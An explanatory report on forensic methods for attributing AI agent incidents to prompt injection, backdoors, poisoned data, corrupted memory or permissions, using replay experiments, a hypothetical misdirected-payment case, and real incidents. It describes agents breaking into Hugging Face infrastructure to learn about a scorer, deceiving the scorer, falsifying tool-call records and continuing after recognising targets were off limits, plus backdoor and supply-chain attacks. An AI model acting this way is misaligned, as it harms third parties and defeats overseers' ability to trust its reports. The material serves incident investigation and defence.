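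No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these impossible tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. Hard tasks keep an agent working for longer, so the effects of task difficulty and reasoning time are difficult to separate without an experiment that varies each.

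Some security commentators saw the incident chiefly as an access problem. Dubach makes a milder version of this argument in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, where he finds explanations based only on the model weak because security, tools and identity all surround it. Several facts support this view. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for the shared repository. It ran the tests without its usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test that was using the repository as a message board, but they decided they didn't need to stop it.

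The two views explain different parts of the incident. The alignment view explains why the agents tried to get out and carried on after recognising that Hugging Face was off limits, but not why they succeeded or why OpenAI took a week to notice. The access view explains both, but an isolated agent with the same habits would still have looked for a way to cheat.

OpenAI also found in preliminary tests that models could be more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the harness and system prompt it uses in its products. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the setup as well as on the weights. But a few attackers can matter a great deal when agents copy one another. A hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the credentials that started the intrusion.

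Several missing facts make further analysis difficult. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge whether its wording encouraged them to persist no matter what. OpenAI also had METR remove details of how it trained the research model and how much compute the agents could use. METR estimates that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers can't tell which model was more likely to attack without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched on each.

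### Models told that real systems were simulated

OpenAI's agents were wrong about the scorer but correctly identified Hugging Face as real. In separate incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, the test instructions described the targets as simulated, but the evaluations were misconfigured, and Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

A model that attacks what it believes is a practice target is following the test's instructions. The logs could look the same as if the model had knowingly attacked a real company, so an investigator has to read the instructions before drawing conclusions about the model. The investigator should then replay the run in a closed copy of the environment, once with the false statement that the target is for practice and once with a true statement that it is real. If the model stops when told the target is real, the false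 statement was a but-for cause of the attack. If it continues, correcting the instructions would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

The same could have happened in the payments case. If the system prompt still described the bank connection as a test, as it had during the company's trial period, the agent might have tried a new account number with no reason to think that money would move.

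### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Much of the evidence about motive in the Hugging Face case comes from what the agents wrote before they acted, and such reasoning can be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An investigator therefore can't rule out an influence just because the agent never mentioned it.

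Training can make an agent's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. With enough of this training, it stopped writing about cheating but continued to cheat. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning, which may be why these agents wrote so openly. Before relying on an agent's reasoning, an investigator should ask the developer whether the model was trained this way. If it was, reasoning that mentions no intention to cheat is very weak evidence that the model had none.

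The Hugging Face transcripts are more convincing than most because the agents wrote down things that counted against them. They discussed how to deceive the scorer and acknowledged that they were breaking the rules. They seem to have assumed that the scorer would see their actions but not their reasoning, so they had little reason to disguise their reasoning. A statement such as "this is probably what the user wants" would be much weaker evidence, since an agent might write it to justify what it was going to do anyway.

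The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained tool calls whose recorded command or result differed from the real one. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. An investigator should therefore compare an agent's transcript with logs the agent couldn't alter, such as the bank's in the payments case.

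The reader of an agent's reasoning can also introduce errors. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR's investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that the investigators would have noticed.

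An experiment would be better evidence of motive than reading transcripts. If the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, then agents that know the scorer never checks transcripts should have much less reason to attack. Investigators could give new agents that information in a sealed copy of the test and compare how many still try to break in. METR could not have run this experiment on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

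## Telling a fault in the model from a fault in what it read

In the payments case, an investigator can test whether the loss depended on the contractor's model or on a supplier's email by changing one of them and running the agent again. If the parent model, which the contractor started from, also pays the wrong account after reading the email, the loss did not depend on the contractor's training. If the contractor's model pays the right account without the email, the loss depended on the email. The hard part is making a copy of the system that differs from the original only in the component under test.

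### Setting up a replay test

The investigator works in an isolated copy with no connection to the real bank, mailbox or internet. Simulated tools take the place of the real ones and return the responses recorded in the log. The test then has five steps:

1. Restore the model file, harness, context, document store, memory and permissions as they stood just before the first harmful call.
2. Decide in advance what counts as harm, for example any payment order to an account that the supplier hasn't confirmed.
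3. Run the unchanged copy many times. If it never repeats the harm, find out what is missing before going any further.
4. Change one component, keep everything else the same, and repeat the same number of runs.
5. Put the original component back and check that the harm returns.

An investigator can easily start the replay too late. If it starts after the agent has changed the supplier's record, deleting the email will probably not stop the agent from paying the wrong account, because the account number is now in the record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that editing only what the agent has read measures the direct effect of the text. The replay has to begin earlier to include the effects of anything the agent did because of that text. They cite the ChainSWE benchmark, in which coding agents repaired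 58.9% of bugs when they started each repair from correct code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs.

Deleting an email also shortens the context, which could itself affect the agent. To account for this, the investigator can replace the email with a harmless one of the same length, or delete an unrelated email for comparison. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also suggest keeping the text identical but attributing it to a different source. They describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which this change alone raised the rate at which models corrected a wrong claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. In the payments case, the investigator could present the supplier's sentence as if the employee had typed it. If the agent obeys it equally often either way, it probably makes little distinction between the company's instructions and a stranger's.

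### Checking the copy against the real run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp at Salesforce tested whether a restored system behaves like the original. They saved a simulated agent task at 24 points, using tools that failed at random either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed program made the agent's choices, so no language model added randomness. The saved copies passed a hash check, but runs continued from them differed from the live run at 9 of the 24 points with the 5% failure rate and at 20 of the 24 with the 20% rate.

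The saved states left out the system's position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Five copies of each saved state always agreed, so comparing them would not have revealed the omission. Once the researchers restored that position too, all 24 continuations matched the live run.

The differences never changed the final outcome in this experiment, so an investigator who looked only at the outcome would have missed them. Nobody has measured whether they would change a language model's behaviour, so it is safer to compare the unchanged replay with the original log step by step before changing any component.

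### What each explanation predicts

The investigator should record, for every run, whether the agent tried to make the wrong payment and whether the payment went through. The three middle columns of the table are about the attempt.

| Explanation | Parent model replaces the fine-tune | Suspect passage removed | Store restored to an earlier date | Permissions narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Stops, unless the parent learned from the same data | Stops, but returns with any similar email | Continues | Payment blocked, attempts continue |
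| Backdoored fine-tune | Stops | Stops if the passage contained the trigger | Continues, unless the trigger was in the store | Payment blocked, but attempts may stop if the trigger includes the permission |
| Prompt injection | Usually continues | Stops | Continues, unless the agent saved the text | Payment blocked, attempts continue |
| Corrupted retrieval or memory | Usually continues | Stops if the passage is the corrupted entry | Stops | Payment blocked, attempts continue |
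| Tool-permission failure | Depends on what prompted the payment | Depends on what prompted the payment | Depends on what prompted the payment | Payment blocked, whatever prompted it |
| No attacker | May stop or continue | Usually continues, unless the passage confused the agent | Usually continues, unless an outdated entry misled the agent | Payment blocked, but a persistent agent may try another route |

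Narrowing the permissions blocks the payment in every row, so it can't identify what prompted the agent. The other three changes are more useful for this, especially in combination. For example, if the harm stops when the investigator restores the store but continues when they swap in the parent model, the most likely cause is a corrupted entry in the store.

### When the email misleads both models

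Suppose the investigator has found a suspicious email and replays the payment 20 times in each of three setups, with these invented results:

| Setup | Wrong payments |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune, with the email | 18 of 20 |
| Parent model, with the email | 17 of 20 |
| Fine-tune, without the email | 0 of 20 |

This points to the email. The parent model, which the contractor never trained, makes the wrong payment about as often as the fine-tune, and the fine-tune stops making it when the email is removed. Chance is not a realistic explanation for the email's effect, because 18 wrong payments scattered at random among the fine-tune's 40 runs would all land in the 20 runs with the email about once in 600 million tries.

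The comparison between the models is less precise. With 20 runs each, the fine-tune's true rate of wrong payments could be anywhere from 17 percentage points lower than the parent's to 27 points higher. The contractor's training may therefore have contributed to the loss, but using the parent model instead would probably not have prevented it.

Somebody could also have planted a backdoor in the parent before the contractor began work. The fine-tune might then have inherited it, and all three results would look the same. The investigator can check by giving the email to a model from an unrelated developer. If that model also pays the wrong account, the email is probably enough to mislead an ordinary model. If it pays correctly, it may just be more cautious, so the result doesn't prove that the parent has a backdoor.

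### When only the fine-tune goes wrong

Now suppose the fine-tune again makes the wrong payment in 18 of 20 runs, but the parent model makes it in none. The fine-tune also makes it in none when the email is removed from its context. The loss then depended on both the fine-tune and the email, which has two obvious explanations. The email may have contained the trigger for a backdoor, or the contractor's training may have unintentionally made the model more prone to prompt injection.

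Rewording the email can help to distinguish a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase from a general weakness to prompt injection. The new version should make the same request with different words, layout, dates and names. Translating the email changes almost every word. If the fine-tune still pays the wrong account in 16 of 20 runs, it is probably prone to injection in general. If it never does, the backdoor becomes more likely.

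The new wording might also be less persuasive, so the investigator should try several versions. They should then remove the request but keep the phrases around it. If a harmless email containing one of those phrases still causes the wrong payment, that is strong evidence of a hidden trigger.

Rewording doesn't work if the trigger is a meaning instead of a phrase. If the contractor had trained the model to misdirect money whenever a supplier announces a change of bank, every faithful rewording would contain the trigger. The model would keep paying the wrong account, just as a model prone to injection would. The investigator therefore needs to change what the email asks for as well:

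| Email given to the fine-tune | Model prone to injection | Backdoor triggered by a phrase | Backdoor triggered by a meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same request, new wording | Usually obeys | Pays correctly | Pays the wrong account |
| Same phrases, no request | Pays correctly | Pays the wrong account if the trigger is still there | Pays correctly if the request carried the meaning |
| Unrelated hidden request, such as renaming a file | Often obeys | Usually ignores it | Usually ignores it |

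The unrelated request shows whether the model is generally susceptible or has a narrow backdoor. The investigator should also give the same request to the parent model, because even a clean model sometimes obeys such requests.

Some cases will remain unclear. Honest training on invoices could teach a model to accept every announced change of bank and nothing else, and a contractor could teach it exactly the same behaviour on purpose. No test of the model's responses could distinguish the accident from the sabotage, so the investigator would need evidence about the training data and the people who chose it.

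### How much 20 runs can show

Both examples rely on results of 0 out of 20, which don't prove that the true rate is zero. If $r$ is the probability of a wrong payment in each run, 20 clean runs in a row have a probability of $(1-r)^{20}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$r = 1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14.$$

The one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 14%, because a higher rate would produce 0 out of 20 less than 5% of the time.

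That uncertainty matters little when the agent went wrong in 18 of 20 runs with the email. Even if it went wrong in 14% of runs without the email, the email would still account for at least $(0.9-0.14)/0.9$, or about 84%, of the wrong payments at the observed rate. But 20 clean runs are not enough to justify putting the agent back to work. An agent that misdirects one payment in 100 would pass such a test about 82% of the time. The company would need 299 clean runs to bring the upper bound down to 1%.

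Rare faults are also harder to trace. Suppose the unchanged agent makes the wrong payment in only 10% of runs. If an investigator removes an unrelated email and runs the agent 20 times, all 20 runs will be clean about 12% of the time. An investigator who tests 30 emails this way, one at a time, should expect three or four to look like the cause by chance. Confirming any promising result takes more than 20 fresh runs.

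These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the harness stores the model's answer and reuses it, 20 runs may amount to one run counted 20 times.

### Conditions that are hard to reproduce

A hosted model may give different answers to the same prompt even with a fixed random seed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that providers process requests in batches of different sizes, which can slightly change the rounding in a model's calculations. Outputs can therefore vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most probable next token. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed repeated its outputs exactly. The payments company may be able to get exact repeats this way if it has the fine-tune's weights, but an investigator using a hosted model has to compare rates over many runs.

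The provider may also have retired the model. Tests on its successor can still show that an email can mislead a similar model. But if the successor pays correctly, the old model may have had a fault, or the new one may be better at resisting such emails. Testing the email on several other models helps to establish how persuasive it is, but can't rule out a fault in the retired model.

Web pages cause a similar problem because their owners can change them, and an attacker has good reason to remove a hostile page. The simulated browser should therefore return the page as the agent originally received it. But once the investigator has changed a component, the agent may request a page that wasn't recorded because the agent never visited it in the original run. Fetching the live page would introduce a second change. The investigator can stop such runs and count them separately, but if there are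 many, the remaining runs may no longer be representative.

A model may also behave differently if it notices signs of a test, such as a bank called "Dummy Bank" or a mailbox with only one email. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident changed their behaviour because they wrongly expected a scorer to check their transcripts. The replay should therefore use realistic names, the original date and the usual clutter. If the unchanged agent behaves well in the replay, the investigator should check its written reasoning for remarks about a test, though it may have noticed the test without mentioning it. Failing to reproduce the harm doesn't rule out a fault in the model or the email.

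### Software that reruns agents

Shah's tool automates much of this procedure. It can replace what a tool returned, edit the context, force a particular action or switch to another model from a chosen step onward. It then runs the agent forward many times and reports how often the harm occurs, with a confidence interval.

An investigator can also leave everything unchanged and have the model make the decision again. Shah uses this to find the step at which a harm became hard to avoid. In one example, a customer-service agent reads a hostile message, looks up an order, decides to give a refund and then issues it. The call that issues the refund only carries out the earlier decision. Repeating an early step also makes the agent redo every later decision, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which repeating still makes a clear difference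 to the outcome.

This works less well when a hostile text nearly always succeeds. If the payments agent pays the wrong account in 90% of runs with the email, repeating any of its decisions will usually lead to the same payment, so no step will stand out. The investigator has to change the email or the model to see a large effect.

Shah tested the method on artificial decision processes with a known cause. In one, two steps had to go wrong together, and the method gave them nearly equal shares of responsibility, 0.44 and 0.45. The demonstrations used simulated tools, so they don't show how well the method works on a complicated company system.

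*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a related tool that changes individual steps, reruns the later ones and looks for the smallest repair that makes the task succeed. The tool repaired many failed runs in mathematics, programming and web research. But a successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the original fault. An extra instruction to phone every supplier could prevent the wrong payment whether the email contained an injection or the model had a backdoor.

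Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders examine 41 papers on agent failures. One found a single paper whose researchers restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three. None of the closest methods they reviewed, including Shah's, came with a reported measurement of how often restored runs matched the original. Investigators can use these methods, but should measure this themselves.

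### Finding the faulty step from a transcript

Reading a transcript is much cheaper than rerunning an agent, and many researchers have tried to automate it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark called Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. A method has to name the responsible agent and the "decisive error", which they define as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn failure into success. If $Z$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, a mistake by agent $i$ at step $t$ is decisive when

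$$Z(\tau)=1\quad\text{and}\quad Z\big(\tau^{(i,t)}\big)=0,$$

where $\tau$ is the original run and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the run with that mistake corrected. The definition describes an experiment, but the labels came from three experts who read the transcripts. They spent about 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated method at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

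Newer models do considerably better even without a special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked models to name the faulty step. Claude Opus 5 named the right step in 51% of the short transcripts and 36% of the long ones. They also found that small models contain more information about the fault than their answers show. A 7-billion-parameter model named the right step at most 14% of the time on short transcripts, but a simple classifier applied to its internal activations identified it 48% of the time.

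Several recent methods organise the transcript before making a judgement. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, map which steps used information from earlier ones and follow errors through the map. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, look for points where an agent misused the information it received. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, work backwards from the final result to select the steps that led to it. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, train a small ranking program on the words and fragments of words in each step. The table shows how often these methods found the exact step:

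| Work | Failures in the test | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | All 184 in Who&When | 52.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | 126 shorter transcripts in Who&When | 54.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | 58 longer transcripts in Who&When | 31.0% |
| Duan and colleagues | 218 natural failures in TraceElephant | 27.1% |
| Luo and colleagues | 1,140 in LongRCA, averaging 156 steps | 23.6% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 with an injected error, from Who&When Pro | 80.3% |
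| Guo and colleagues | 811 with an injected error, from Who&When Pro | 80.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 with an injected error, from Who&When Pro | 90.9% |

Scores are much higher when researchers have inserted the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro was built by inserting single errors into successful runs and keeping only the cases where the run then failed. Its labels therefore have much stronger causal support than labels based on expert opinion. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes performance on the benchmark's single-agent cases as nearly saturated.

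But inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Guo and colleagues found that an extra field in the data identified the inserted step in 636 of 811 runs, and they removed the field before their tests. When Duan and colleagues tested their program on agent software that it hadn't seen in training, it found the right step in 49.0% of cases, slightly fewer than the 49.4% it would have got right by always choosing the last step.

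An investigator could use these methods to decide which part of a long log to read first. In the payments case, a good method might identify the step where the agent changed the bank details. That wouldn't settle whether the email or the weights were at fault, because the agent would have taken the same step either way. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't rerun the agents with the identified steps corrected. People may also reasonably disagree about which mistake was decisive. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a benchmark of 289 expert-labelled cases that allows for more than one view.

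Counting causes across many transcripts can mislead too, because the count partly reflects how often each route was tried. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied a collection of simulated attacks in which 84.9% of the successful ones had reached the agent through a response from an online service. That route was about as common among all the attack tasks they could classify, at 84.6%. After adjustment, the data showed no clear difference in risk between service responses and local files.

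### Grok's system prompt

A transcript may also leave out text that the model reads in every conversation. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. Someone who had only those conversations could easily have suspected poisoned training data, because nothing in the users' messages prompted the topic.

xAI blamed an edit to Grok's system prompt that told the chatbot how to answer on a political subject, according to a statement that Ezell and colleagues quote secondhand. By that account, the problem came from what the model read, but it persisted across conversations, as a fault in the weights would, because each new conversation had the same system prompt.

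The explanation comes from the company, so an outside investigator would want to confirm it. The prompt's change history should show who made the edit, when, and whether they had permission. The investigator could then run the same weights with the old prompt and the new one. If the topic appears only with the new prompt, nobody needs to search the training data for the cause.

Ordinary updates can change a model's behaviour in the same way. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt in September 2024 to instruct the model never to call news from after its training period unverified or a rumour. A user who noticed the difference might have assumed that Anthropic had retrained the model.

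Before blaming the weights in the payments case, the investigator should therefore compare the system prompt, tool descriptions, model version and retrieval settings with those from before the loss. Suppose somebody had recently added "process suppliers' new bank details without delay" to the system prompt. Both the fine-tune and the parent model would read it, and both might pay the wrong account after the email arrived. Without the email, neither would have new bank details to process. The results could be identical to those from a case where the email misled both models, and only a replay with the old system prompt would show that the company's instruction had helped to cause the loss.

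## When causes combine or imitate one another

The replay tests are meant to find one component whose removal stops the harm. They can mislead an investigator when the payments agent had two faults. Removing either fault prevents the loss if both were needed, but if either was enough, removing only one changes nothing. If one fault caused the other, the result depends on how far back the replay starts.

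### Two causes that need each other

A backdoor that makes a model obey hidden instructions does nothing until somebody sends it an instruction. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, tested models trained in two ways to resist injected prompts. On a phishing task, hostile text alone worked up to 39% of the time against the weaker defense, StruQ, and at most 0.4% of the time against the stronger one, SecAlign. When a model trained with SecAlign also had a matching backdoor, the attack worked about 98% of the time. Calling such an attack either a "prompt injection" or a "backdoored fine-tune" would be correct but incomplete.

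The success of a prompt injection can also depend only partly on poisoned training data. In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) poisoned the data that teaches a model which responses people prefer, to make the model more likely to follow injected prompts in general, without a fixed trigger. Poisoning 10% of one dataset raised the success rate of a common injection attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by an average of 33 percentage points, and the model's scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

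If a clean model would have obeyed the supplier's email half the time and the poisoned one obeys it 83% of the time, about 40% of the wrong payments depend on the poisoning, and the other 60% would have happened anyway. A fine-tune that obeys every rewording of an email in the replay tests probably has no narrow trigger, but somebody may still have deliberately trained it to obey such emails.

### Two causes that are each enough

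A hostile email and a note in the supplier's record may both give the same false account number, and the agent may act on whichever it reads. The investigator deletes the email, but the agent finds the number in the record and pays the wrong account. The investigator then restores the email and corrects the record, but the agent pays the wrong account again, so testing each source separately makes both look harmless.

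An attacker might plant the same falsehood twice for this reason. But if a clerk had copied the number from the email into the record, the email would have caused the note, and blocking the email in time would have prevented both.

### An email in May and a payment in July

When an agent has memory, one cause can create another long before any harm occurs. In May, the payments agent reads in an email that a supplier has changed banks, and saves this as a fact. In July, an employee asks it to settle an invoice. The agent retrieves the memory, changes the bank details and pays the wrong account. An investigator who sees only the July log would probably blame corrupted memory, because the evidence of prompt injection is in the May log, which may have been deleted.

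Deleting the email from the mailbox in July would not stop the payment, because the agent no longer needs the email. Deleting the memory would stop it. The payment would also not occur in a replay that starts in May without the email, because the agent would never have saved the memory. The email and the memory are both but-for causes, and the email is the entry point.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a misdirected payment caused by both an attacker's document and a fault in the agent's memory system. The attacker puts payment details in a PDF for new suppliers and says that they apply only until 30 June. The agent reads the PDF on 30 May and saves the details without the end date, so the memory system treats a temporary arrangement as permanent. On 13 July the agent sends a payment to an obsolete account.

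Besides giving that illustrative example, the researchers ran 310 test cases on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and later caused the intended harm in 50.3%. A language model judged most of the results and agreed with two human reviewers about 91% of the time.

Tools that look for a single faulty step can select different steps in such a chain from the same facts. *HPFA* (2026), a method for tracing errors in a model's reasoning, treats the earliest step whose correction could rescue the run as the root cause. Here, that would probably be saving the memory. Shah picks the latest step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference, which might be the change of bank details. When several steps qualify, Deng and colleagues use a language model to compare how directly each one explains the failure. An investigator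 who reports "the decisive step" should say which rule they used to select it.

### Scoring two suspect passages

An example with just two passages, A and B, shows how the common scores go wrong. For simplicity, the agent in the table either always makes the wrong payment (1) or never does (0).

| | Either passage is enough | Both passages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads neither | 0 | 0 |
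| Agent reads only A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent reads only B | 1 | 0 |
| Agent reads both | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each passage | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each passage | ½ | ½ |

Leave-one-out scoring removes one passage at a time and checks whether the loss still occurs. If either passage alone is enough to cause the loss, both score 0. If both are needed, each scores 1, so the scores add up to 2 for a single loss. Shapley values, which average a passage's effect over every selection of the others, always add up to 1. But they give each passage 1/2 in both cases, so the company can't tell from them whether it must remove both passages, as in the first case, or only one, as in the second.

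These problems also affect models, agents and individual steps in a task. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that two models with identical responses each get a Shapley value of one half, even though the system would lose nothing without one of them. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team in which every agent has an exact copy. Leave-one-out fails there because the missing agent's copy does its work. *CausalFlow* has a similar weakness because it scores a step by whether replacing that step alone turns failure into success. If two errors would each ruin the task, correcting only one isn't enough, so neither gets a score.

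The investigator can separate the two cases by testing all four combinations. If $v$ is the rate of wrong payments for each combination, the interaction between the passages is

$$v(A,B)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\emptyset).$$

This equals −1 when either passage alone is enough and +1 when both are needed. It is 0 when each passage adds the same risk whether or not the other is present. Real agents give values in between, with a margin of error that depends on the uncertainty in all four rates.

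### How the number of tests grows

If each of $n$ suspected causes can be present or absent, there are $2^n$ combinations. Five suspected causes give 32 combinations, and testing each one 20 times takes 640 runs, which a company could manage. Thirty suspicious emails give 435 pairs and more than a billion combinations in all.

Researchers reduce this number by assuming that most combinations don't matter. *SPEX* (2025) uses this assumption to find interactions among about 1,000 pieces of input, and reports that earlier methods could handle only about 20. SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs, according to *ProxySPEX* (2025), a later version that needs about a tenth as many. ProxySPEX assumes that when several pieces of input interact, smaller groups of the same pieces usually interact too. These methods could still miss an instruction that an attacker had split across many passages. If a test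 includes each passage with a probability of one half, an instruction split across five passages appears in full in only one test in 32.

An investigator who only wants to find a set of emails that was enough to cause the harm can use a simpler search:

1. Start with all 30 emails and remove one.
2. If the harm continues, leave that email out for the rest of the search. If the harm stops, put it back.
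3. Do the same with each of the other emails.

The emails that remain are enough to cause the harm, and the harm doesn't occur if any one of them is removed. The search takes 30 rounds instead of a billion. If either of two emails is enough on its own, the search keeps only one of them, so the investigator should remove that one, restore the others and search again.

The method can miss combinations that share an email with a set it has already found. It also assumes that adding an email never prevents the harm, which would be wrong if one of the 30 were a fraud warning from the bank.

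### Necessary conditions and cut sets

Matsuoka approaches combined causes from the side of prevention. He analyses a worst case in which many agents carry the same hidden rule and destroy data when a signal arrives. He calls it "Order 66", after the order in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its commanders. Six conditions must hold together:

$$C = I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U$$

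- $I$: somebody has implanted a malicious rule in the weights, the memory or the harness.
- $D$: the rule persists until somebody uses it.
- $T$: a trigger activates it.
- $A$: the agent has the authority to act.
- $W$: something valuable is within reach of that authority.
- $U$: detection and recovery fail to contain the damage.

The attack must also reach many agents, and Matsuoka gives three routes. A widely used model or plugin can carry the rule from the start, or shared memory can pick it up after release. In both cases, the trigger comes later. Infected agents can also pass the attack to one another.

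A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal blocks every route. It is minimal if it includes no unnecessary conditions. Every route needs all six conditions, so each one is a minimal cut set by itself. The routes are alternatives, so a defender who can't remove any of the six has to block all three routes. They could do this by stopping both the broadcast of triggers and the spread between agents, or by securing new releases, controlling what enters shared memory and stopping the spread between agents.

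All six conditions are needed, but any one of the three routes is enough. A company can therefore scan every model it downloads and still be open to an attack through shared memory.

Some ways to interrupt a chain of causes are more dependable than others. Nobody can be sure that a model contains no hidden rule or that no trigger will reach it. A check outside the model can reliably block a forbidden action if the agent can't bypass it. Protected backups can limit the damage, but they don't prevent the first deletion.

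The conditions are necessary for this scenario but not for every harm. An email can mislead a clean model immediately, without an implanted rule or persistence, so a company that concentrated on those two conditions would still be exposed to ordinary prompt injection.

Cut sets don't apportion blame either. The formula treats all six conditions alike, so it can't show that a fraudster who planted a rule is more culpable than a manager who gave the agent too much authority. Matsuoka points out that the person who implants a rule, the person who activates it and the person who benefits may be three different people. A court would want to know what each of them knew, intended and had a duty to do, and the formula includes none of this. The party least at fault may also control the condition that is easiest to remove. The payments company could have required a phone call before every change of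 bank details, but that doesn't make it responsible for the fraud.

### Evidence for every link

Each step of the Order 66 scenario has happened in a laboratory or a real incident, but Matsuoka found no public case up to 5 August 2026 in which the whole sequence occurred. He grades the evidence for each step, from controlled experiments to confirmed incidents, and states that these grades "do not compose upward". Good evidence for every step shows that the sequence is possible, but an investigator can show that it happened only with a case that went through all the steps and enough evidence to identify the mechanism at each one.

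The rule is just as useful for a single incident with partial logs. In the payments case, an investigator might find the same false bank details in a May email and in the memory store, and a payment to that account in the July log, but no log of the May conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues' finding that some models save nearly all such false memories can't fill that gap, because it shows only that the agent could have saved this one from the email. An employee might have read the same email and told the agent to remember the new account, or the memory might have come from another document.

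The investigator needs evidence that connects the email to the false memory. A memory entry that records which conversation the agent created it in would be very good evidence. A distinctive mistake that appears in both the email and the memory would also help. Without either, the investigator should report that the store contained the false memory, that the payment followed, and that the email is a possible source.

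An investigator who takes the rate for one stage of an attack from a study of email assistants and the rate for the next from a study of payment agents can't assume that multiplying them gives the overall rate of harm. In MemSecBench, the malicious content persisted in 84.2% of cases and went on to cause the harm in 59.6% of those. Multiplying these rates gives roughly the overall rate of 50.3%, because the second rate covers only cases that had passed the first stage.

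### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, AWS released a version of Amazon Q, its coding assistant, that contained an attacker's instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources. The assistant runs as an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the malicious change to 13 July, the release to 17 July and the discovery to 23 July.

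AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the project's build system held an "inappropriately scoped" access token for its code repository. The attacker used the token to add malicious code, and the next official release, version 1.84.0, automatically included it. According to Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, the code was supposed to call the Amazon Q command-line agent when the extension started, but a syntax error stopped it from running.

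A second bulletin from AWS (2025) describes an earlier step in the attack. CodeBuild, the service that compiled the software, could automatically run code proposed by a stranger, and that code could extract a repository access token from the service's memory. AWS found that an attacker had used this method to get a token for repositories including the one that held the extension.

Outsiders could check only part of this account. mbgsec (2025) reconstructed some of the attack from a public archive of GitHub activity and warned that evidence was disappearing quickly. The archive keeps the identifier of each code change, which can still lead to the code after its branch is deleted. But in The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity said he still hadn't seen the proposed changes that extracted the token. By Matsuoka's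 rule, the account of that step depends mainly on AWS's word.

AWS also revised its account as it learned more. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reports that the company first said the code hadn't affected end users, but later found that the code had reached their computers but hadn't run.

"What caused it" therefore has several defensible answers, depending on what "it" means:

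| Question | Defensible answer | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Who put the instruction there? | An attacker, on purpose | Identify the attacker and remove their access |
| How did the attacker get the token? | The build service ran a stranger's code where the token was available | Keep outside contributions away from credentials |
| Why was the token enough to change the product? | It gave write access to the repository | Narrow the token's permissions |
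| Why did the change reach users? | The release process included it automatically | Review changes before release |
| Why did it delete nothing? | The attacker made a syntax error | None, because this was luck |

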